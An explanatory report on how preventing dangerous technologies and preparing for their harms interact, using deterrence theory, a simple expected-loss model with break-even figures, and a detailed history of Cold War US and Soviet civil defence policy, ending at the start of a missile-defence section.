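# Preventing dangerous technologies and preparing for them: when the two conflict and when they help each other

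## Prevention and preparedness: meanings and effects on each other

Prevention is action that lowers the chance that a dangerous technology is built, spreads or is used. Preparedness is action taken in advance to reduce the harm if prevention fails. For example, staying in the kitchen while oil heats on the stove is prevention because it makes a fire less likely, while keeping an extinguisher by the door is preparedness because it limits the damage if a fire starts. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is one of the aims of preparedness.

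Governments face the tasks of prevention and preparedness with technologies that could kill on a large scale. Prevention includes treaties against a weapon and export controls that stop its parts from reaching new countries. Export controls are an example of nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or people. Preparedness includes shelters, vaccines, food stocks and evacuation plans.

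People have often argued that preparing for a danger can undermine efforts to prevent it. Critics have said that shelters make nuclear war easier to contemplate, that research on defences against germ weapons can produce germ weapons, and that planning for a warmer climate weakens the will to cut emissions. The usual reply is that a society that puts everything into prevention will be unprepared when prevention fails. A similar dispute exists over artificial intelligence (AI), where some would restrict the most capable systems and others would prefer to strengthen society against their misuse. Who is right depends on how prevention and preparedness affect each other, and the answer need not be the same for nuclear weapons, viruses and AI.

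### Deterrence and arms control

Prevention and preparedness are hardest to tell apart in the case of war, because states arm partly to avoid it. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening punishment for it, or by making it unlikely to succeed, which strategists call denial. A country can deter an invasion by punishment if it could destroy the invader's cities, or by denial if no army could cross its border. Either way, it has to be ready to fight. The political scientist Samuel Huntington began *Arms Races* with the Latin adage that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, and contrasted it with the equally common belief that arms races end in war.

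Nuclear weapons gave the adage new force. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military establishment had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and that from then on "its chief purpose must be to avert them". Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), quotes the passage and describes two theories of how wars begin, which lead to opposite advice about preparing. According to deterrence theory, war comes when a state lacks the strength or the credible threats to dissuade a challenger, so a state that prepares more is safer. According to the spiral model, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure; they respond in kind, each side misreads the other, and hostility grows until they fight. Writers usually cite 1939 as the example for deterrence theory and 1914 for the spiral model, though Jervis adds that neither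 case fits its model closely.

The spiral is sharpest when whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage. A peaceful state that thinks war very likely may then attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. When one side takes precautions, the other sees them, concludes that war is nearer, and gets ready to strike. Strategic stability is the condition in which no rival gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The reasoning that preparations can provoke an immediate attack is sound, but the historical support for it is thin. Jervis takes the danger seriously but doubts that it explains much of the past. He finds it hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off just after it started, and he thinks that aggression and long spirals of hostility have been more potent causes.

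Arms control, meaning any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability, grew out of this way of thinking and aimed at both prevention and preparedness from the start. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, gave it three objectives, as summarised in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009): making war less likely, cutting the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and limiting its scope and violence if it comes. Making war less likely is prevention, and limiting its violence in advance is preparedness. Schelling had already paired these aims in a 1960 essay, republished as Schelling (2005), in which potential enemies collaborate on military matters to make war less likely, or less wide and violent.

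In the 1950s most people treated disarmament and military policy as separate subjects, if not opposed ones. Schelling and Halperin instead held that arms control and national military strategy should have substantially the same aims, and that an agreement could even allow more of some weapon if that made a first strike less tempting. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, likewise acknowledged that arms control might not reduce the level of armament by every measure. According to Larsen and Wirtz, many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

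The two aims can conflict even when people hold both. Fear that a small war will grow into a total one helps prevent small wars, so an agreement that makes such growth less likely may make small wars more common. In a passage that Jervis quotes, Schelling and Halperin conceded this and thought that accepting it could be reasonable in exchange for greater protection against total war. That depends on how many more small wars there would be and how much harm the agreement would avert, and they gave no numbers for either.

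### Anticipation, resilience and layers of defence

Outside military affairs, Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, drew a related contrast between anticipation and resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He used anticipation to mean predicting dangers and stopping them before they do damage, and resilience to mean coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them how to recover. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

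His main reason was that planners often lack the knowledge that anticipation requires. As Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*, a planner who wants to anticipate a harm has to know what it will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations, which people can use on problems that no one predicted. A rich country with good hospitals is better off in almost any epidemic, including one caused by a new disease.

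The argument is strongest where each error does limited harm. A society can learn from an unsafe drug or a collapsed bridge because most of its members survive. Trial and error doesn't work where a single error could cause general catastrophe, as Wildavsky had accepted ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people in such a precarious situation would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Much of the dispute over dangerous technologies is about which of them could cause a catastrophe through a single error.

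Wildavsky's distinction also differs slightly from the one between prevention and preparedness. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is preparedness, but it depends on forecasting a particular threat, as a ban does, whereas good hospitals do not. His case against anticipation therefore supports general preparedness but gives little support to a costly measure against one particular threat.

A newer scheme, from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), has three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response makes it less likely to grow into a severe global one, and resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in human extinction. Preparedness covers most of response and resilience, since people can build up both before anything happens. To cause human extinction, an engineered virus would have to get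 past the safeguards against terrorists making and releasing it, then past quarantine and treatment, and finally reach everyone, including people in isolated communities and on submarines.

The probability of extinction from a given risk is then a product of three numbers:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone or stops humanity from ever recovering. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the product is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves the product, whatever its starting size. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should look for the number that money can halve the most times, regardless of how many percentage points it would drop. For example, if a large asteroid strikes and does damage, the damage will almost certainly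 be global, so g is close to 100% and hard to reduce. The money should therefore go to deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and to securing food supplies, which lowers e.

If spending can improve every layer, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all of them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This advice holds for large budgets, but a small budget may run out before the cheap improvements in the best layer do. They acknowledge that their analysis also leaves out interactions between the layers. In their example, traffic restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, which would weaken resilience, but might also happen to hinder a terrorist. If strengthening one layer weakens another, the case for spending on both has to account for that loss.

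### A model of the two efforts

The economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two things a person can do about a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. In this report's terms, self-protection is prevention and self-insurance is preparedness.

A stripped-down version of their model is enough for most purposes. Let x be what a society spends on prevention and y what it spends on preparedness. The chance of disaster, p(x), falls as x rises, and the loss in a disaster, L(y), falls as y rises. The expected loss is the chance times the loss, p(x)L(y), and the society wants the lowest total of

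x + y + p(x)L(y)

This line includes the three things Schelling and Halperin aim to reduce: the likelihood of war (p), its violence (L), and the cost of preparing for it (the money in x and y).

It makes sense to add to prevention until the last unit of money saves exactly one unit of expected loss, and the same goes for preparedness. With p′ and L′ for the rates at which p and L change with spending (both negative), the two conditions are

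−p′(x)L(y) = 1  and  −p(x)L′(y) = 1

The condition for prevention includes the size of the loss, L(y). The better prepared a society is, the less it loses in a disaster, and the less it gains by avoiding one. A 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10, so a preventive measure that halves the chance saves 5. If shelters or vaccines have already halved the loss to 50, the expected loss is 5 and the same measure saves only 2.5. Prevention also lowers the value of preparedness, since preparing for a disaster is worth less once it has become rare. Economists would call prevention and preparedness substitutes here, because more of one lowers the value of adding to the other. If more of one raised that value, they would be complements.

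In the example, prevention and preparedness do not conflict, because neither harms the other. Each alone reduces the expected loss from 10 to 5, and together they reduce it to 2.5. A government that trims its preventive spending a little after building good shelters may be spending its money well. A fall in prevention as preparedness rises is not, by itself, evidence of harm.

Ehrlich and Becker used expected utility, which, unlike the simple version, accounts for the possibility that a person may dread one ruinous loss more than many small losses with the same total. For a society with that attitude, a measure that makes the worst case less severe is worth more than the expected loss alone would suggest.

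Their analysis also found that buying insurance and self-insurance are substitutes but that, surprisingly, buying insurance and self-protection can be complements, as Courbage (2001) reports in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. This is because prevention lowers the price of a policy if the insurer charges less to customers who face less risk, and a person with a large policy gains more from the discount.

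Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply this to whole countries, which usually have no insurer to turn to. They imagine an island that floods every other year, where the islanders can build dikes (prevention) or store food in dry years for the next flood (preparedness). Dikes leave more dry years between floods, so the islanders can build up the same stock by saving less food each year. Without dikes, they must save the whole stock in the one dry year before each flood. With six-foot dikes, the flood comes every sixth year, and they can spread the saving over five dry years. With fifteen-foot dikes, it comes every eleventh year, and they need to save only a tenth of the stock each dry year.

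Now suppose that separate ministries run the dikes and the stockpile. If the stockpile fully makes up for flood losses, the islanders are equally well off in wet and dry years. The dike ministry therefore sees no remaining harm to prevent and builds nothing, overlooking what rarer floods would save the other ministry. Ihori and McGuire describe this as a self-inflicted form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or do less to prevent harm, because one is protected from the consequences. It is self-inflicted because the country itself bears the loss, which usually falls on someone else. They conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to insurance and too little to lowering the odds of war and catastrophe. The derivation is convincing for ministries that ignore each other's costs, but it only describes incentives, and figures from actual budgets would be needed to show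 how far governments behave this way.

### When preparing raises the risk

The discussion so far has assumed that preparedness does not change the chance of disaster, except by taking money from prevention. The more serious objection is that preparing directly makes disaster more likely. We can use the model to work out how large that effect would have to be for preparedness to do more harm than good.

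Suppose a measure cuts the loss by a share r, so that a disaster costs (1 − r)L in place of L, and suppose it also raises the chance of disaster from p to q. The expected loss was pL and is now q(1 − r)L. Preparing still pays as long as q(1 − r)L is less than pL, which is to say as long as

q < p / (1 − r)

If preparing cuts the loss from a disaster by a fraction r, the chance of disaster can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − r) before the benefit is gone. The increase that exactly cancels the benefit is the break-even rise in risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 100. A measure that cuts the loss by 30% lowers the expected loss from 10 to 7. If preparing also raises the chance to about 14.3%, the expected loss returns to 10, so the break-even rise is 4.3 percentage points.

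| Share of the loss that preparedness removes | Factor by which the risk may rise | Highest acceptable chance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11.1% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 20.0% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 50.0% |

These figures leave out the cost of preparing. If the measure in the example costs 1 unit, the highest acceptable chance of disaster drops from 14.3% to about 12.9%. A high starting risk raises that limit. If a disaster already has an 80% chance of happening, a 30% cut in the loss is worthwhile however badly preparing affects prevention, because the break-even chance is above 100%. People who agree on every fact about shelters or vaccines can therefore still disagree about preparing if some think the disaster nearly certain and others think it remote.

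The top row of the table shows the limiting case, a disaster whose harm nothing can reduce, such as an event certain to kill everyone once it began. Here r is zero, the factor is 1, and any rise in the chance of disaster is a pure loss. Preparedness has no benefit even if it leaves the risk unchanged, so the whole budget belongs in prevention. A person who believes that a danger is close to this limit will see little point in preparing for it and will consider even a slight weakening of prevention unacceptable.

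It is easier to estimate how much preparing reduces the loss from a disaster than how much it raises the chance of one. Engineers can test how much radiation a shelter keeps out, and doctors can test a vaccine. The effect on the chance of disaster depends on how rivals, voters and scientists respond, which no one can test by experiment. The formula is most useful for working out how large an effect a critic of preparing has to show. If a measure would reduce the loss by 30%, the critic must make it plausible that preparing raises the risk by more than 40%. If it would reduce the loss by only 2%, a rise of just over 2% is enough.

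Expected loss also adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. If one country builds shelters and the extra risk of war falls on its neighbours, building may lower that country's expected loss while raising the world's.

### Effects to look for

Preparedness can damage prevention by several routes, and each calls for different evidence.

- The two can compete for money and attention. McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, put the direct cost of American strategic offensive and defensive forces at about $45 billion over five fiscal years, and studied how leaders should divide such a budget. Competition does harm only where the money or time would otherwise have gone to prevention. A civil defence budget that comes out of road building takes nothing from diplomacy.

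- Moral hazard is at work when the people who have protection take more risks because of it. Jervis gives a version for statesmen: if they thought crises easy to manage, they would feel less pressure to keep crises from arising. To establish the effect one has to find a change in the behaviour of those whom the protection covers, and a fall in preventive spending is not enough, since substitution alone would produce it.

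- Preparations can alarm a rival. A state finds it cheaper to carry out a threat if it can shield its own people from the reply, so measures that look defensive from inside may look like groundwork for an attack from outside. Shelters and evacuation plans, which the United States reviewed in 1978, are open to this reading. What counts here is the rival's perception, and a shelter that would save few lives could still cause alarm.

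- Official plans can make the danger seem acceptable. This can happen even if the plans protect no one. If a government hands out instructions for surviving a disaster, citizens may come to think of the disaster as normal or tolerable and stop pressing for measures against it. The evidence would have to come from public opinion and from the conduct of politicians.

- Researchers can create the danger while studying it. Anyone who wants to test a vaccine against a new pathogen may need the pathogen, and it can then escape or fall into the wrong hands, as can the knowledge of how to make it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the escape of an engineered pathogen from an experiment, despite precautions, among the accidents that could lead to extinction. In this case preparing adds to the risk directly, without any change in what rivals or voters think.

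Effects in the other direction receive less attention in the theoretical writing, but the model has room for them too.

- Prevention can buy time for preparation. Many preventive measures only delay a technology's arrival or spread, and a critic may call them futile for that reason. A delay is worth a good deal if people use it to get ready. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between foreseeing a dangerous AI capability and its becoming widely available. If nobody prepares in the meantime, the same delay merely postpones the loss.

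- Some instruments serve both aims. A laboratory network that can identify an unusual germ quickly helps doctors to contain an outbreak, and it may also help investigators to trace an attacker, who then has more reason to fear punishment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the boundaries between their layers are not crisp and that one activity may help at several stages. With an instrument of this sort a government can avoid part of the choice between x and y, because the same money lowers both p and L.

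- Protection can make an attack pointless. This is deterrence by denial, and it turns the worry about rising risk upside down. If a measure cuts the loss by 30% and also discourages enough attackers to cut the chance of an attack by 20%, an expected loss of 10 falls to 5.6, where the protection alone would have brought it to 7. The gain is smaller if the attackers merely move to a softer target. It also depends on there being someone who decides whether to attack: no vaccine stockpile makes a laboratory accident less likely.

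## Civil defence against nuclear attack

Civil defence protects a population against enemy attack through measures such as shelters, evacuation and stocks of food. It is a clear case of preparedness, because shelters cannot stop a missile. Strategists have long disagreed about whether it also makes an attack more or less likely. In 1977 and 1978, President Jimmy Carter's administration examined the whole dispute in a review known as PRM-32.

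Soviet preparations prompted the review. In October 1977 Samuel Huntington, by then on the staff of the National Security Council, summarised the intelligence agencies' findings for Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (Huntington, 1977). The agencies found that the Soviet Union had about 117,000 full-time civil defence workers, shelters for about 110,000 top officials and for 10–20% of its urban population, and plans to evacuate its cities in a crisis. They estimated that an American attack with 2,200 weapons on Soviet economic targets would kill 50–70 million Soviet citizens if the country had less than two hours to prepare, and 5–10 million if it had more than a week. Huntington expected these figures to leak and to produce demands that the United States "do something".

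The National Security Council's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–32* ordered the review of what both countries' programmes meant for strategy and what the United States should change. Huntington chaired the working group.

### Three views of civil defence and deterrence

The agencies could not agree on how civil defence affects the risk of war. In *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, Huntington summarised their three positions for Brzezinski and explained the politics behind them.

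The argument that civil defence strengthens deterrence assumes that rivals count defences as well as weapons when they compare their strength, and that an attacker considers how many of its target's people would survive. It also assumes that a larger surviving population helps a country recover, and that deterrence requires a willingness to act, which leaders lack if they cannot protect their people. On this view, if the Soviet Union alone had protection, Moscow might coerce Washington in a crisis and take more risks. The National Security Council staff proposed a policy of "equivalent survivability", under which similar proportions of each country's leaders, people and economy would survive a war. In the working group, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the two civil preparedness agencies supported it.

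Other officials thought that civil defence made no difference to deterrence. They argued that arsenals were so large that no leader would count shelters in the strategic balance or take much comfort from uncertain estimates of survivors. They saw no demonstrated link between the number of survivors and a nation's recovery, and they assumed that civil defence had never influenced a decision in a past crisis. People who held this view could still disagree about funding. Huntington expected the State Department and the budget office to favour civil defence as insurance, a modest expense that would save lives if deterrence failed without changing the chance of failure. He expected the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to dismiss it as a myth.

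Another view, which the summary did not attribute to any agency, was that civil defence makes war more likely because it gives policymakers the illusion that they can limit the destruction, and they then take greater risks. This assumes that leaders greatly overestimate what civil defence can do. People who took the argument furthest thought that exaggerated claims for a programme could do more damage than the programme itself. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, extends the worry to the public, who might come to regard nuclear war as "survivable" when they had thought it "unthinkable".

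Officials who wanted civil defence as a deterrent and those who feared it would create an illusion of safety both assumed that leaders who feel protected act more boldly. The officials wanted American presidents to have that confidence because they thought Soviet leaders might already have it. If the assumption is right, an American programme could make Moscow more cautious and Washington less so, and the net effect on the chance of war is hard to predict. If it is wrong, most of the deterrence argument fails, and the main reason left for civil defence is to save lives if war happens anyway.

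### Lives saved and the break-even rise in risk

The working group set out five programmes, but the practical choice was between continuing the existing level of spending, at $700 million over five years, and adopting a larger programme, at $1,625 million. The extra money would go mainly to crisis relocation, which meant moving people out of cities and other likely targets as a crisis built. Towns in safer areas would house the evacuees, protect them from fallout and feed them for up to 30 days. Under the existing programme, the country would need about a year of intensive preparation to carry out such plans. The larger programme would cut that to one or two weeks. Huntington considered this essential because Moscow had not given a year's notice of its moves in Berlin or Cuba.

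For a massive nuclear exchange in the mid-1980s, the agencies estimated that 35–65% of Americans would survive the immediate effects under existing plans, and 60–90% with evacuation. At the midpoints, evacuation raises survival from 50% to 75%, or about 55 million more people. The attack would still damage 70–90% of the industrial targets, and the group rated economic survival as low under either programme.

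The cost hardly affects the comparison. The extra $925 million comes to about $17 for each additional survivor if war were certain, and about $1,700 if the chance of war were 1%. The comparison depends mainly on whether the programme changes that chance. At the midpoints of the estimates, the programme cuts deaths from 50% of the population to 25%, so by the break-even formula it reduces expected deaths unless it doubles the risk of war. Few critics of civil defence have claimed an effect that large. The table shows how the result changes under other readings of the estimates.

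| Assumption | Deaths without the programme | Deaths with it | Factor by which the risk of war may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints of the estimates | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Most optimistic end of each range | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Most pessimistic end of each range | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
| The enemy aims at the evacuees | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Only half of possible wars give enough warning | 50% | 37.5% | 1.33 |
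| Half of the immediate survivors die later | 75% | 62.5% | 1.2 |
| Half of the survivors die later, and only half of wars give enough warning | 75% | 69% | 1.09 |

The first four rows use the working group's estimates. Huntington thought that survival with evacuation would be much nearer 90% than 60%, and complained that ACDA had insisted on the low figure. The shares in the last three rows are only illustrations, because nobody knew how much warning a war would give or how many people would die after the first month. Together, the two assumptions shrink the margin so much that a 9% rise in the risk of war is enough to cancel the benefit.

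All these figures leave out foreigners. The same war would kill 25–55 million Soviet citizens, whom an American evacuation would not save. Counting their deaths lowers the factor of 2.0 to about 1.6, which still excludes deaths in Europe.

ACDA officials pressed hardest on the later deaths, objecting that the group had neglected what would happen after 30 days. Huntington expected them to say that the survivors would envy the dead, and he replied that the survivors should decide that for themselves. On the long-term effects, he answered that any judgment about the world a month after a nuclear war was 90% conjecture, and that some protection which might work was better than none. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks survival worthless, but it doesn't answer the objection about numbers. Later deaths reduce the benefit of evacuation whether or not anyone can forecast them, and leaving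 them out treats them as zero. Eight years later, the intelligence agencies still had no estimate. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) does not assess Soviet recovery beyond the short term because the climatic and biological effects of a massive exchange were too uncertain.

Evacuation could even increase later deaths. The working group recorded the argument that a large surviving population would quickly use up the stockpiles and overburden what was left of medicine and industry. In the extreme case, if the remaining food could keep only half the population alive, raising immediate survival from 50% to 75% would save nobody in the end. Others in the group thought workers were the most basic resource for recovery, and most initial survivors had a good chance of returning to useful work.

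In January 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, announced plans for very accurate missiles, which could destroy military targets with smaller warheads. The Defense Department then raised the possibility of a limited nuclear war, in which each side would strike the other's forces and civil defence would keep civilian deaths low. *Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell, 1976) is a debate between three physicists about whether this had changed the case for civil defence. Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner argued in favour of civil defence, and Sidney Drell argued against it. Protection from fallout should save a larger share of potential victims in a limited war than in an all-out one, because fewer bombs would fall on cities. But the illusion argument is also strongest for a limited war, since that is the only kind of nuclear war a leader might think worth risking.

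*The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense* (Weinstein, 1983) reviews the dispute over the Soviet programme, much of which was about transport and food. T. K. Jones, an analyst who became a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, had concluded that with three days' warning the Soviets could protect their machinery with sandbags and bracing, and resume production within 4 to 12 weeks. Critics replied that the factories would have no electricity, fuel or railways, and that an attacker could defeat the sandbags by exploding warheads at a lower altitude. The evacuation plan required some 17 million city dwellers to walk 30 miles and then build their own shelters, in a country with severe winters and chronic food shortages. Weinstein agreed with the critics about recovery, and thought the United States would face many of the same problems. He still favoured a modest American evacuation programme,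 because people would flee the cities anyway and some planning would reduce the chaos. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had also predicted that people would flee, but concluded that no plan was necessary because Americans would drive to the hills as they do on a holiday weekend.

The Policy Review Committee (1978), a group of senior officials under Defence Secretary Harold Brown, met on 3 August to discuss the review. Their positions were closer than Huntington had predicted. Like the budget office, Spurgeon Keeny, ACDA's deputy director, chose to keep spending level and put more of it into evacuation planning. The State Department leaned the same way, but the Joint Chiefs wanted the larger programme. Brown said the option to evacuate was worth $100 million. Keeny answered that he feared an insurance policy would raise illusory expectations.

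Keeny's fear and ACDA's complaint about later deaths reinforce each other. Leaders' temptation to take risks depends on how many survivors they expect, even if far fewer people would live. A programme that convinces people but does not work is therefore the worst kind, because it raises the risk and saves few lives. The estimates a president was likely to see covered only immediate survivors, and some supporters of ACDA's position called them dangerous for that reason. Bardyl Tirana, who ran the Pentagon's civil defence agency, thought the remedy was to talk more openly. He told the committee that if the government expanded the programme without explaining its purpose, it would encourage the public to believe that civil defence would be effective.

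### Evacuation in a crisis and at the negotiating table

Brzezinski was more concerned with how the two governments would bargain in a crisis than with casualties. He imagined a confrontation in which the Soviets evacuated in an orderly way while Americans fled their cities in confusion. The president would then negotiate from a weak position and might have to choose between war and surrender. Brzezinski argued that if both countries had comparable protection, neither would gain by evacuating, so neither was likely to do it.

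Evacuation is also dangerous because it takes days and the other side can see it. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, told the committee that an American strike in the first 6 to 36 hours of a Soviet evacuation might kill slightly more people than if they had stayed at home, and that the number would fall rapidly from the second day. The working group estimated that a strike at the midpoint would kill 30 million more people than a strike after the evacuation was complete. The evacuation would also warn the United States, and Brown said that American forces could reach a high state of alert within 48 hours. A government that begins to evacuate therefore exposes its people for a day or two while its rival prepares for war. This is the spiral of mutual precaution that Jervis described, and an American evacuation could start it as easily as a Soviet one.

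Brzezinski also wanted to build up civil defence in order to trade it away. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They had agreed in SALT I to restrict missile defences, and he wanted civil defence to play the same part in a future SALT III, in which both sides would give up civil defence and air defence. The Carter administration had already tried and failed to interest Moscow in limits on civil defence. Brzezinski thought that the Soviets would probably ignore another approach if it came immediately, but would respond in a year or two if the United States enlarged its programme first. If they still refused, that would show how seriously they took the idea of fighting a nuclear war.

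Under this plan, preparedness would help prevention by giving the Soviets something to bargain for. But the plan is hard to reconcile with the argument that civil defence is insurance. If evacuation planning would save 55 million Americans, a president should be reluctant to give it up for an agreement that left the missiles in place. The bargain makes sense only for someone who cares more about how civil defence affects crises than about the lives it would save. Abandoning evacuation plans is also harder to verify than limiting missile launchers, because the government would still have its roads, buses and copies of the plans. Brown rejected Brzezinski's argument at the meeting. SALT III never took place, so nobody found out whether the Soviets would have traded.

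### Crisis relocation under Carter and Reagan

Within two weeks of the meeting, National Security Council staff circulated a draft policy with a new name, "enhanced survivability". The draft combined the main rationales. It presented modest improvements as insurance in case deterrence failed, and added that they would contribute "to some degree" to the strategic balance and make it harder for the Soviets to coerce the United States. The American programme did not have to resemble the Soviet one. Carter settled the matter in Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41) of 29 September 1978, which, in Weinstein's account, committed the country to crisis relocation planning.

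Ronald Reagan went further in February 1982 with National Security Decision Directive 26 (NSDD-26). In the White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982), he described civil defence as "an essential ingredient of our nuclear deterrent forces". By the end of 1989 the government was to have plans and equipment in place to try to keep about 80% of the population alive, if there was enough warning to disperse people from the cities. He also asked for studies on protecting key industries, including some 4 million places in blast shelters for their workers. Carter's officials had wanted to avoid a large difference between American and Soviet deaths. Reagan wanted civil defence to help maintain the perception that the strategic balance was "favorable to the US", and to help the population survive even a protracted nuclear war. A Soviet planner could read that as preparation to fight such a war and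 come out ahead, much as American analysts had read the Soviet programme.

Crisis relocation depended on local governments, which had to write the plans and agree to take in evacuees. Tirana warned in 1978 that most of the federal civil defence budget went to keeping state and local organisations in the programme, and that they would withdraw if the federal government spent the money elsewhere. In the early 1980s many towns and counties refused to take part for a different reason. Their councils, along with groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, objected that the plans could not work and made nuclear war seem acceptable. Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a booklet on the dangers of nuclear war instead of an evacuation plan.

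The campaign is some evidence against the fear that official plans lull the public, because here the plans seem to have roused people instead. A plan that assigned one town's residents to another town's school gymnasium made nuclear war concrete and gave councils something to vote on. Opponents of nuclear weapons found the plans a useful target. However, this evidence comes from one country at a time of high tension, and a quieter programme might have had a different effect.

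Congress was not enthusiastic about Reagan's programme either. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) put its cost at $4.2 billion over seven years, an average of $600 million a year, but Congress kept annual appropriations below $200 million in the first half of the decade. The budget had already fallen from $750 million in 1962 to less than $100 million by the late 1970s, according to the Heritage Foundation, which attributed the cuts to a belief that civil defence made no sense without a working defence against missiles. *Our Missing Shield*, a history of the American programme, attributes the lack of money mainly to the indifference of presidents and Congress. Neither explanation has much to do with the fear that shelters make war more likely.

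By the mid-1980s the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had taken over civil defence in 1979, had given up on crisis relocation. Huntington had predicted that the new agency would give priority to natural disasters unless it had a clear policy on nuclear war. In Reagan's 1982 directive, help with natural disasters was only an additional benefit. The White House's *U.S. Civil Defense* (1987) put support for managing all kinds of emergencies first among the programme's principles, so far as it was consistent with preparing for an attack. This was a move towards the general preparedness that Wildavsky preferred.

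### Whether civil defence made leaders bolder

If protection makes leaders more willing to risk war, the effect should have been strongest on Soviet leaders. In estimates that Huntington passed to Brzezinski, a week of preparation cut Soviet deaths from about 60 million to about 7.5 million. By the break-even formula, Soviet leaders could then have accepted eight times the risk of war without raising the expected number of deaths.

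In *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), the CIA concluded that the Soviets almost certainly expected civil defence to improve their chances of survival, but could not be confident about how much protection it would give. The CIA therefore did not believe that it would embolden Soviet leaders to deliberately expose their country to a higher risk of attack. This leaves open the possibility that they would bargain harder in a crisis, which can raise the risk of war without anyone intending one. In the 1986 estimate, most of the agencies held that the Soviets saw their programme as an advantage over the United States, and that their decisions in a crisis would depend on many other military and political factors. The State Department dissented, seeing no sign that the Soviets thought civil defence made more than a marginal contribution to their strength. The agencies had also detected no new civil defence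 initiatives after relations with the United States worsened in 1980, though they warned that their information was limited.

Later testimony supports the more relaxed reading. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists. The interviewees said that no one in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive a nuclear war. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 had found that the Soviet Union could not win such a war even by striking first. A general recalled a 1972 exercise at which leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85% of industry. He said Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to know whether it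 was definitely an exercise.

The interviews are the most direct evidence against the idea that Soviet leaders wrongly believed they could survive a nuclear war. But they are recollections, and the officers had reasons to describe their side as cautious. Most of their comments were about nuclear war in general and are relevant to civil defence only indirectly, in that leaders who thought such a war unsurvivable are unlikely to have taken risks because of their shelters.

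The American record is less informative, because no president ever had a civil defence programme good enough to give him confidence. The officials who thought civil defence irrelevant assumed that it had never affected a president's decision in a crisis. Even if they were right, we can't tell from this what presidents would have done with a good programme. The lack of one also limits what anyone can conclude about the break-even figures. The record gives little support to the claim that civil defence doubled the risk of war, but an increase of 9% would be too small to detect from it.

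There is much better evidence that civil defence alarms a rival. Soviet shelters and evacuation plans helped to bring about PRM-32 and the American programme that followed. Some analysts, including the historian Richard Pipes, argued that losses in the low tens of millions might seem acceptable to leaders with the Soviet Union's history. Even the policy for those who considered civil defence a myth included a suggestion that the United States monitor the Soviet programme and adjust its own forces or targets to cancel any improvement. If the United States had done so, the Soviets would have spent money on protection and faced more warheads as a result.

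It is less clear whether American civil defence alarmed Moscow. Turner told the committee that experts disagreed about whether the Soviets paid attention to American defences, and he expected a better programme to have only a mild effect on them. The former Soviet officials did say they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, partly because its missiles were poorly protected. The silos had little cover and stood close together, so the missiles looked useful only to a country that meant to fire first.

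## Missile defence and the treaty that limited it

Missile defence means destroying incoming warheads before they land. Like shelters, it limits the damage once someone has decided to attack, so it counts as preparedness. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do almost entirely without it. They left their cities open to each other's missiles because they thought this would make war less likely.

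The dispute began in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union started to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), or interceptors, around Moscow. The US Army wanted to deploy its own system, Nike-X. On 6 December 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, debated the deployment with the Joint Chiefs of Staff in front of President Lyndon Johnson. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records both sides' arguments.

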